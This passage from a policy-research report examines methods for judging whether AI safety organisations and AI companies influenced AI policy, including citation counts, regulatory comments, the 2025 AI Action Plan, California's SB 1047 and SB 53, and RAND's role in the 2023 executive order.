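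Their visibility did not fall along with their apparent influence. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) covered an attack on the AI safety network by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, along with Open Philanthropy's reply that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Sacks was giving these groups national publicity because he opposed them, but the coverage would still count in their favour in a tally of media citations.

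### 2026: a letter among other causes

Spending to get the attention of American politicians was far higher in 2026 than in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) reports that spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before. AI companies and their executives were also funding super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) ahead of the midterm elections. According to Sludge (2026), one called Leading the Future had $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta and Anthropic had funded others.

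The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in this setting in July 2026. If politicians talked more about AI after July, the letter would be only one possible reason. Election campaigns give candidates a reason to talk about whatever their donors and opponents are spending money on. Incidents involving AI systems, or a new model that can do something earlier ones could not, can alarm people who have never heard of the letter. A researcher who only compared June with August would attribute the effects of all these events to the letter.

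A better test is possible because these causes should affect different parts of the agenda. A letter about pace should increase talk of pace, and some politicians might borrow its phrases or name its signatories. A security incident should increase talk of security, containment and liability, especially on the committees that deal with those subjects. New capabilities should prompt questions to the agencies that test models, probably soon after each release. If attention rose mostly on security and hardly at all on pace, that would be evidence against the letter having caused the rise, even if the timing fitted.

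Attention to an incident starts when the public learns of it, which can be weeks after it happened. A letter and a disclosure may be only days apart, so a monthly count would not separate their effects, but daily records of speeches and hearing announcements might. The letter's organisers may also have been responding to the same incidents or models as the politicians, just as the letters of 2023 followed ChatGPT. In that case, the letter would be partly an effect of those events and partly a cause of what followed.

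The strongest evidence would come from legislators who acted after July. If a senator had drafted a bill before the letter was published and cited the letter only when introducing the bill, the letter gave her an argument, as the extinction statement seems to have done for Sunak. If she had refused to sponsor the same bill in June and her staff recorded that the letter changed her mind, its organisers could credibly claim to have influenced her. Until such records are available, any estimate of how much the letter contributed would be a guess.

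## Public comments and citations in government documents

Government documents sometimes show where an idea came from, because officials cite work they have used, whereas politicians seldom name their sources in speeches. In the United States, organisations also send written submissions to agencies, and researchers can compare what they requested with the policy that followed. Citations and submissions are both dated, which makes them useful for hoop tests. But officials can cite a report to support a decision they have already made, and a policy can match a submission that nobody in the agency read.

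### How Overton finds citations

Researchers often count citations in government documents with Overton, an index of policy documents that launched in 2019. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton contained in June 2025. Overton defines a policy document as one written mainly for or by policymakers, so the index includes reports from 1,244 think tanks as well as government papers. Governments produced 85.7 per cent of the documents, intergovernmental organisations 8 per cent and think tanks 6 per cent.

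A citation in a policy document may not come from a government. Suppose Overton finds 40 documents that cite an AI policy organisation's report. If other think tanks wrote 28 of them and intergovernmental organisations wrote seven, only five show that anyone in government knew of the report.

To find citations, Overton's software scans a document for passages that look like references and extracts details such as the title, source and year. It looks up academic works in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to find their DOIs (permanent identifiers). It looks up other policy documents in Overton's own index. Overton can therefore record a citation to a think-tank report without a DOI only if it has already indexed the report. An organisation that isn't among Overton's sources could seem to have no citations.

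The software also can't detect ideas that officials used without credit. Murat and colleagues found detected references to academic work in only 4.7 per cent of government documents, and to other policy documents in 7.4 per cent. For think-tank documents, the figures were 31 and 38 per cent. Officials may use less research than think tanks do, use it without citing it, or cite it in ways that Overton misses. Because of uncredited use, citation counts would most understate the influence of an AI policy organisation that works mostly through private briefings.

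Over 92 per cent of the documents contain no detected academic reference, while one contains 14,633. Because an ordinary average would depend heavily on a few very long lists, Murat and colleagues use a logarithmic one:

average = exp(mean of ln(references + 1)) − 1

If nine documents contain no references and a tenth contains 99, the ordinary average is 9.9 per document, but this formula gives about 0.58. With a similar adjustment, an institute would not look prominent across government just because one official annex cited it 99 times.

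Citation counts are also hard to compare across places and years. European Union documents contain references more often than American ones, so a group in Brussels could collect more citations than an equally influential group in Washington. Counts can also rise over time because Overton's software can match more references between policy documents as its index grows. If citations to an AI safety organisation doubled between 2023 and 2026, a researcher should check whether citations to older think tanks rose as well.

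### Whom governments cite

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) mapped about two million American policy documents produced by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies from 1998 to 2021. The paper classed a document as "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific publication. When government bodies cited science-based documents from outside their own organisation, they cited think tanks most often. The documents they cited without scientific references came mostly from other government bodies.

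This pattern was especially clear in Congress, which fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that outside groups supply analysis legislators lack the time to produce. But the data cover every subject and stop two years before several AI safety organisations opened in Washington, so researchers cannot use them to derive a rate for AI.

Congressional committees also drew more on left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and more on right-leaning ones under Republican control, particularly in the House. An election can therefore change how often committees cite an institute, as well as how often they invite it to testify.

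The two sides also cite different research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang of the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both party camps. Some of this gap may exist because a paper cited only once can't be cited by both. Still, if committees under both parties cite an AI policy organisation, one party's sympathy can't fully explain the citations.

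Think tanks, too, mostly cite their allies. In Kim and colleagues' data, left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division grew over two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks became more insular.

Kim and colleagues also found that think tanks that cite science more often in their documents are cited more by other think tanks, and they treat these citations as a measure of influence. But the citations reflect influence among think tanks, which may have little to do with influence on government. For example, AI safety organisations with the same funder could cite one another frequently even if no officials read their reports.

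Anyone counting government citations would also have to read them, because a citation doesn't always show influence. An agency that paid RAND for a study will probably cite it, which shows only that the agency used work it had commissioned. A committee may cite an institute to reject its argument. Citations are most useful when officials give an organisation's work as their reason for a choice and an earlier draft shows that they had planned to do something else.

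### What organisations submit on AI

The best study of AI submissions examined what evidence people send to federal agencies that are considering AI policy. Tran and colleagues searched the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From 208 results they chose 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 had a strong connection to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

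The dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed files without usable text and near-duplicates from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments. One of their statistical models includes all 2,664 but lists only 26 dockets, which suggests that the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

Tran and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They labelled 101 comments by hand to check the results. About 82 per cent of the citing sentences the model extracted were correct, and it found about 90 per cent of those that people had found. It found only about 65 per cent of commenters' affiliations, though for many comments the researchers could take these from government records. A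 second AI system sorted organisations by their main activity and was right 84 per cent of the time in a test of 100. The researchers then kept only its more confident answers and classified 54 organisations by hand.

The result was 26,540 citations. Just over half led to websites, including news articles and company pages. About a fifth were research articles, and slightly fewer were government documents. The table shows how many citations each type of commenter made relative to businesses, for comments of the same length. A figure of 2 means twice as many.

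| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 | 3.33 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19 |

Trade associations differ from business in how much they cite research articles, and government bodies and universities differ from it in how much they cite legal sources, but these three differences could easily be due to chance. The others are clearer. Firms cite mostly websites, while the associations that represent them cite far more law, which might reflect a division of labour.

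As in the data on witnesses, AI policy organisations would be split between categories. Tran and colleagues put a unit of a larger organisation in its parent's category, so CSET would count as a university, while most independent groups would count as civil society.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture" holds that well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking by submitting large volumes of technical information. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in AI comments, but their design could have hidden some of it. They compared comments of equal length, although a firm that wants to overwhelm an agency can write more. They also removed appended reports, which seem a likely place for technical material. And much of what AI companies know about their own systems has no published source to cite.

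The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow a policymaker's options, and "honest brokers", who widen them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite every kind of source at two to three times the rate of businesses. This reading is generous, because an AI safety organisation could cite dozens of papers, laws and government reports in support of a single proposal. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations, and they concede that their indicators don't measure these roles directly.

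Some organisations also mostly cite themselves. Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent cited work by their own organisation at least once, but 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. These 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. Of the research articles that universities cited, 40 per cent were their own, against 16 per cent for businesses. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict their conclusion in one passage that businesses refer to their own research most often. Almost two-thirds of the in-house research that businesses cited consisted of preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

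Preprints made up 42 per cent of the research articles in the comments. Tran and colleagues compare this with Suh and Byrne's finding that preprints rose from 5 per cent of citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. An AI policy organisation therefore doesn't have to wait for journal publication before officials will use its research, and counts that include only peer-reviewed articles would miss much of the evidence.

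Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any of these citations changed an agency's mind. Many of the dockets had not led to a regulation, so they often had no final rule to compare the comments with.

### What agencies do with comments

When an American agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to invite and consider public comments. Courts can strike down the rule if the agency disregarded the comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains that judges long treated an agency's response to comments as part of the test of whether a rule was arbitrary, and that about a decade ago the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty. Agencies therefore have a reason to discuss even comments that did not persuade them.

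Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and compared the comments that agencies cited with changes in the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because citing a comment helps them defend a rule in court while still doing what they wanted.

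If an AI policy organisation announces that an agency cited its comment, the binding text most likely stayed the same, based on Love's figures. The text changed in the remaining third of citations, but this share does not measure influence because the agency could have made those changes for other reasons. An organisation may also have had influence where the text stayed the same, by helping to block a weaker rule.

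Other studies have found that agencies change rules more often on small points than on large ones. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, examined rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response, as Love's explanation would predict.

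A researcher also needs to know how often agencies change their proposals regardless of the comments they receive. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They divided the rules into obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions, and checked which of them changed between the proposal and the final rule. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, but it also revised 51.5 per cent of the rest. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

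When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions became weaker and could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may attract both more comments and more rewriting. If an AI policy organisation comments on a clause and the clause later changes, that alone is weak evidence that the comment caused the change.

Researchers learn more from the direction of a change than from the fact that a change occurred, and they can learn still more from its exact wording. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well AI systems assess comments on American rules, includes a sample of 1,000 cases, each matching a comment with the proposed and final versions of a provision. An AI model classified 13.8 per cent of the cases as ones in which the final text adopted phrasing from the comment, and another 15.8 per cent as ones in which the agency addressed the concern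 in its own words. A human reviewer confirmed 80 per cent of the cases of adopted phrasing. Adopted phrasing was more common in provisions that the agency had added (26 per cent) than in those it had modified (10.8 per cent).

Several commenters may submit the same sentence, especially if they belong to a coalition, and matching text can't show whose copy the agency used. Researchers who look for reused text in legislation have the same problem.

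All these methods depend on having a text from before the comments arrived. Without a published draft, a researcher can't tell whether the government had already planned to address a concern. The basic logic, set out in *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a study of whether activists affect federal rules, is that if a draft policy does not mention a concern, activists raise it, and the final policy addresses it, then their pressure may have mattered. The study found that activists' pressure affected some policies but not others.

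### One request and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published no draft of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to prepare a plan for American leadership in AI, and in February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a request for information, which received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted 9,313 from individuals in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), leaving 755 from organisations and other bodies. It judged 721 submissions likely to contain substantive proposals and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them.

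About 95 per cent of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many were worried about the effect on artists, but the plan contains nothing on copyright. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the organisations' comments with the plan and reported that it also omits two of their other common requests, a federal privacy law and restrictions on high-risk uses of AI.

In its comment, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and technology think tank, stressed the urgency of stopping people from smuggling advanced chips to China and recommended new agreements between governments to close gaps in the supply chain, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. In the plan, the White House promised to make export controls harder to evade by developing new ways to detect violations and working with the intelligence agencies. CNAS's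 preference attainment on smuggling therefore looks high.

CNAS was one of many commenters on export controls. Anthropic also called for action against smuggling. IFP found 194 recommendations on export controls, most of them for strengthening the controls or making them work better. Some commenters proposed location tracking for chips, software to trace exports, and sharing intelligence with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls. The intelligence-sharing proposal is at least as close to the plan as an agreement between governments would be.

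The White House might well have promised stricter enforcement even if CNAS had submitted nothing. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the Commerce Department had already restricted exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei, and the January 2025 order made national security one of the purposes of American AI policy. The IAPP lists export controls among the subjects on which the White House went further than commenters had asked, and attributes these mainly to the administration's own priorities.

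CNAS could still have influenced the details, or given officials who already favoured enforcement a better argument for it. To support that claim, CNAS would need to point to something in the plan that few others had requested and that the administration had not already favoured. Stopping smugglers doesn't qualify, because many others had requested it and the administration already favoured it.

### Inferring company influence from similarity

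*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, applies the same comparison to companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir submitted comments on the plan. Dinesh measures how closely the plan reflects their priorities, finds strong similarities on state regulation, model evaluations, open models and permits for data centres, and concludes from this that companies shaped the plan.

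He argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments. That duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule, and the plan is only advisory. Even where the duty applies, it shows only that officials should have read a comment. Love's evidence suggests that they often read and cite comments without changing anything.

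Comparing only companies causes a larger problem. On open models, whose parameters anyone can download, Dinesh credits Meta because no other leading AI company asked the government to promote them. But CNAS, CSET and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, all supported open models in their submissions, according to Just Security. IFP counted 156 recommendations on open-source AI. Meta may still have been the most persuasive advocate, but being the only one of seven companies to make the request is no evidence of that when think tanks were asking for much the same thing.

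The evidence on model evaluations has a similar weakness. Dinesh traces the plan's support for testing AI systems to Amazon and Anthropic, but Google, CNAS and CSET had also asked the government to work with private laboratories and the intelligence agencies to assess security threats from AI. IFP found 605 recommendations on gathering evidence of AI's risks, a topic that developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid. AI policy organisations could therefore claim to have influenced this part of the plan with at least as good a case as the companies, though their influence would be no easier to prove.

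Some of the matches are also looser than they appear. Several companies wanted Congress or the administration to override state AI laws, and Dinesh writes that the plan effectively does this. But according to the IAPP, the plan only tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain discretionary funds, and they may limit the money if those rules would make it less effective. This threatens some states' funding but does not create the single national standard that some companies asked for.

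Export controls are Dinesh's main example of companies losing. He notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta argued against strict controls but that the White House promised stronger enforcement anyway. The example is useful because a study that reported only agreement could not show a limit to company influence. But the companies and the White House were partly discussing different things, since a government could accept all three companies' positions and still pursue smugglers. Google objected to the burden of the Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, and Meta wanted an exemption for open models.

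In May 2025, two months before the plan came out, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Companies that disliked the rule had therefore already got much of what they wanted on export controls before the plan in which they supposedly lost. Anthropic wanted action against smuggling and got it in the plan itself. A researcher could conclude that the companies won or that they lost, depending on which company and which part of the policy the researcher examines.

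Dinesh's best evidence concerns permits. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and a faster process under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers work in rivers and wetlands. In the plan, the White House proposed to explore a nationwide data-centre permit under that section. Dinesh counts Meta's requests as two successes, though they look more like one. Even so, the match is much more specific than a shared wish to build data centres faster, which appears in many of the 1,129 recommendations IFP collected on infrastructure.

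Bayes' rule shows why the specific match is worth more. In terms of odds, it becomes:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the match if the comment mattered / chance of the match if it did not)

Suppose a policy is certain to match any comment that influenced it. If the White House had a 0.8 chance of promising faster permits without the comment, a match on that promise multiplies the odds that the comment mattered by only 1.25. If it had a 0.05 chance of choosing a nationwide permit under Section 404 without the comment, a match on that choice multiplies the odds by 20. From a starting probability of 0.1, the match on faster permits raises the probability that the comment mattered to about 0.12, and the match on the Section 404 permit raises it to about 0.69. The 0.69 would fall quickly if other commenters had made the same suggestion, or if officials had already been working on it.

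A researcher also has to count the requests that failed. With 4,784 recommendations available, almost any plan would match a good many of them. Suppose a company made 30 requests and 12 of them appeared in the plan, a success rate of 40 per cent. That rate would be much less impressive if organisations with no contacts in the White House got 35 per cent of theirs. The researcher would also need to compare requests of similar difficulty, because a company can easily raise its rate by asking for what the administration has already promised. Dinesh describes many successes and one defeat but does not list every request, so his readers can't calculate a rate for any company.

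Even a specific and unusual match would not prove that the comment caused it. Dinesh reports that Meta had spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying since 2020, more than any other company he examined. Its staff may have already suggested the permit to officials in person and used the comment to put the request in writing. An AI policy organisation with no lobbyists and few contacts might have only its comment. In that case, a match on an equally unusual request would be weaker evidence of the influence of money and stronger evidence that officials read the comments they receive.

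## Drafting and passing rules

The AI Action Plan was hard to study partly because the White House published no draft of it. Legislatures usually leave better records. Once a proposal has been drafted, researchers can often find out who asked for it, how each version differed from the last and who voted for it. These records are closer to the decision than testimony or media citations, but they show what changed much better than why.

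Formal sponsorship is the most direct sign that an organisation was involved in a bill. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organisation that has asked for the bill, campaigns for it and often helps to write it. The member who introduces the bill is called its "author" in California, but its "sponsor" in Congress. California's legislative staff list the sponsors in their official analyses, so a researcher doesn't have to rely on an organisation's own account. But a sponsor may supply most of the text or little more than its name.

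An organisation can also publish a model bill, a text that legislators in any state can introduce. If a later bill repeats whole paragraphs from it, there is little doubt that the organisation wrote them. But the legislator may have decided to act before looking for a text.

Amendments can narrow the search for an organisation's influence to one clause and one week. Votes often help less, because members may vote for a bill out of party loyalty or because they already know it will pass.

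### How software compares texts

To measure how much a bill changed, a program can count the edits between two versions. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, recommend a family of methods called minimum edit distance. The program splits each version into words, then finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the old version into the new one. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. Then:

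D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a word, to insert one, and to keep or replace one. The program works through both texts from the beginning, and the last value it calculates is the distance between them.

Suppose the old version is "A developer shall report each incident within 72 hours" and the new one is "A developer shall report each serious incident within 15 days". The program inserts "serious" and replaces "72" and "hours", so the distance is 3. Dividing by the ten words of the longer version gives 0.3.

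Older versions of the method count a moved passage as deleted and rewritten, so moving a 200-word clause can count as 400 edits. Hermansson and Cross designed a program, DocuToads, to recognise such moves. They argue that the number of edited words is a credible indicator of how much a law has changed in substance, because legislators fight over exact wording.

That may be true on average across hundreds of bills, but it is a poor guide to any single clause. Replacing "shall" with "should" turns a duty into a recommendation, and raising a revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million can exempt a company from most of a law, yet each is a single edit. So researchers still have to read the changes the software finds.

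Other programs look for wording shared by different authors, such as a think tank and a committee. A typical program splits two documents into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and searches for runs that appear in both. It extends each match in both directions until the texts diverge, gives less weight to stock phrases that appear in many laws, and ranks the matches for a person to read.

Two texts can match because both are based on a third. California's recent AI bills and the EU's AI Act both define AI with the phrase "for explicit or implicit objectives", and both mention outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A program that compares texts would report a match between them. But the EU took its definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). California's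 drafters probably took theirs from the OECD too, or from a text based on it. If a think tank used the same definition in a model bill, its text would match the California bills and the EU's Act even if it had influenced neither.

Searching for identical words also misses ideas that legislators reword. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, compared meanings instead. They collected 48,970 position papers from 2,558 lobbies and had language models summarise them. For each of 88,853 amendments from the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term, they gave a model the old and new wording and asked for a sentence that a lobbyist who wanted the change might write. They could then look for position papers with a similar meaning.

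Nobody has a list of the true links between lobbies and members, so Suresh and colleagues checked their results against retweets and published meetings. Their best method scored 0.77, which means it would rank a linked lobby and member above an unlinked pair about 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. They say a match shows similar views and doesn't prove influence. The check can't prove influence either, because politicians mostly retweet people they agree with. The study also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers. For a study of AI law, leaving out OpenAI and Google would be a serious gap.

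### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (the youth movement now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that works mainly on economic policy. By then, the state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

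The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, be able to shut it down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

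In June the committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, to explain two of its amendments. Until then, the bill had exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The chamber objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer above the threshold would have to comply.

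The chamber also complained that developers might have to shut down copies of a model they no longer controlled. This time the committee limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, which was much closer to what the chamber wanted. Of the two amendments, only this one moved the bill in the chamber's direction, but a count of citations would record both as successes.

In the same analysis, the committee found one exemption too broad, reported what "the author and sponsors" had meant by it, and rewrote the clause to match that intent. Staff treated the sponsors as people who could explain the text, which suggests much closer involvement than a letter of support would.

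Companies had more effect in August. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that, among other changes, Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. The committee then narrowed the state's power to enforce rules before harm occurred, and legislators dropped a planned state division for frontier models. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

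This is good evidence of influence. The dates fit, the request was specific, and the bill's author, who had no obvious reason to flatter the company, acknowledged it. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". By its own account, then, its preference attainment was about 0.5. But other companies were also pressing for changes. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and Fortune (2024) described the amendments as a response to concerns across the industry.

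Official documents are safer than later summaries for establishing who wanted what and which provisions survived. Chun and colleagues, for example, give two dates for the passage of SB 1047. They also write that legislators removed the duty on cloud providers to check their customers, then list customer checks among the bill's continuing requirements. The state's later analysis of what the bill would have done includes these checks.

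Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked him to, citing statements by two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet the bill he signed a year later also concentrated on the largest models and put its heaviest duties on the richest developers, so his stated reason can't be the whole explanation. He may have objected more to the penalties and the ban on risky releases than to the choice of models, or the bill's opponents may have persuaded him on a point he left out of the message.

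### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. The group's leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. He added rules on transparency and incidents after the group published its final report in June.

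*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the bill's sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety organisation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The table traces four provisions.

| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 after the September amendments |
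|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, or 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | A new state division, within limits | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |

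The expert group's claim to have influenced SB 53 is weaker than the official account suggests. The committee presents the bill as an attempt to implement the group's report. But written safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute were in SB 1047 before the group existed, so the claim that the group originated them fails a hoop test. The group has a better claim to the reports that developers must publish when they release a model, and to the system that lets both developers and the public report incidents.

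SB 53 also departs from the report. The experts cautioned against using a company's size to decide whom to regulate, yet the bill reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits. Anthropic nonetheless cited the report to support the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted its warning about company size to oppose the bill. The report's main contribution may have been political, since Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice.

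Opponents influenced how strict the law was. The committee lists 13 changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", and nearly all reduced what developers had to do. This is stronger evidence than a match between what a group asked for and what changed, because legislative staff stated the cause.

A count of registered positions would have suggested the opposite. The official list has 56 entries in support and nine against, including four that would have accepted an amended bill. Encode seems to be listed three times among the 56, as "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice". The nine included associations representing much of the technology industry. They still wanted further changes, and complained about the $1 million penalty and the lack of time to correct mistakes.

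Anthropic supported SB 53. Its letter describes confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and legislators had only just made those summaries confidential. So Anthropic was endorsing the narrowed version, but the letter doesn't show that Anthropic caused the narrowing. Companies had also influenced the bill through their voluntary safety commitments. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn these commitments into law, and Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did. Without the commitments, legislators would have had to invent the requirements or find them elsewhere.

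The sponsors' best claim to influence is that they promoted a bill that failed, its veto led Newsom to commission a report, and the report gave Wiener a basis for a second bill. Public documents support each step. Newsom might have consulted experts without SB 1047, since he had already ordered state agencies to study AI risks in 2023. Wiener might also have introduced both bills without sponsors. Even so, the sponsors probably made a law of this kind more likely, and their opponents probably made it considerably weaker.

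### RAND and the 2023 executive order

An executive order leaves fewer public records than a bill because officials negotiate the drafts in private. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also set more than a hundred other tasks.

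In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft these reporting rules. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff that national-security officials asked for several analyses, which then informed the order. RAND's spokesman didn't deny that RAND had been involved, and replied that the organisation exists to give policymakers research and analysis.

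Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had already reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. RAND answered that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. That answer concerns funders' influence over RAND, but RAND could have influenced the order even if it was entirely independent of its donors.

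Matheny had good reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, so his account is not decisive, but RAND's reply makes it unlikely that the story was invented. It is harder to tell how much difference RAND made. If officials asked for the analyses, they were already considering action, and RAND may have supplied the labour and expertise for a policy they wanted. This fits well with Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy. Matheny had earlier overseen the Biden administration's policy on technology and national security, and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott had worked with him in the White House, so officials would have known whom to call.

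The order also gave RAND's researchers less than they had publicly or privately recommended. Alstott's proposal of April 2023 and Matheny's recommendation to a House committee were both for licensing, but the order only required reports. In March, the British government had already raised the idea of a reporting duty based on computing power. RAND could therefore have influenced details such as the threshold without being the reason the order contained a reporting duty. Dated drafts that show who wrote them would settle much of this.

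Text matching can also show where later bills reused the order's wording. The order defined a large computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100" gigabits per second. Legislators used almost the same words in SB 1047, which Wiener introduced less than four months later, and SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some of its language remained in use in California. If RAND staff wrote those phrases, they influenced two state bills that they may never have worked on. But the match shows only that California's drafters used the order, or a text based on it.

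### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states then negotiated changes. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Negotiators added obligations for these models after ChatGPT's release, and the provisional agreement of December 2023 included them. Researchers can therefore compare the proposal with the later text to see how the rules on general-purpose models changed.

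*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) records what many organisations wanted at the start. It analyses 505 submissions to a public consultation the Commission held in 2020. Every type of organisation, business included, supported some form of regulation. Businesses worried less about AI's harms than other groups did and favoured looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

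These preferences are useful because organisations stated them before the Commission published its text and so could not have adjusted them to match it. But they can't be scored against rules on general-purpose models, which were not yet under discussion. "Business" is also too broad a category. A European firm that builds products on another company's model would generally prefer that company to carry the legal duties, while the company would prefer the firm to carry them.

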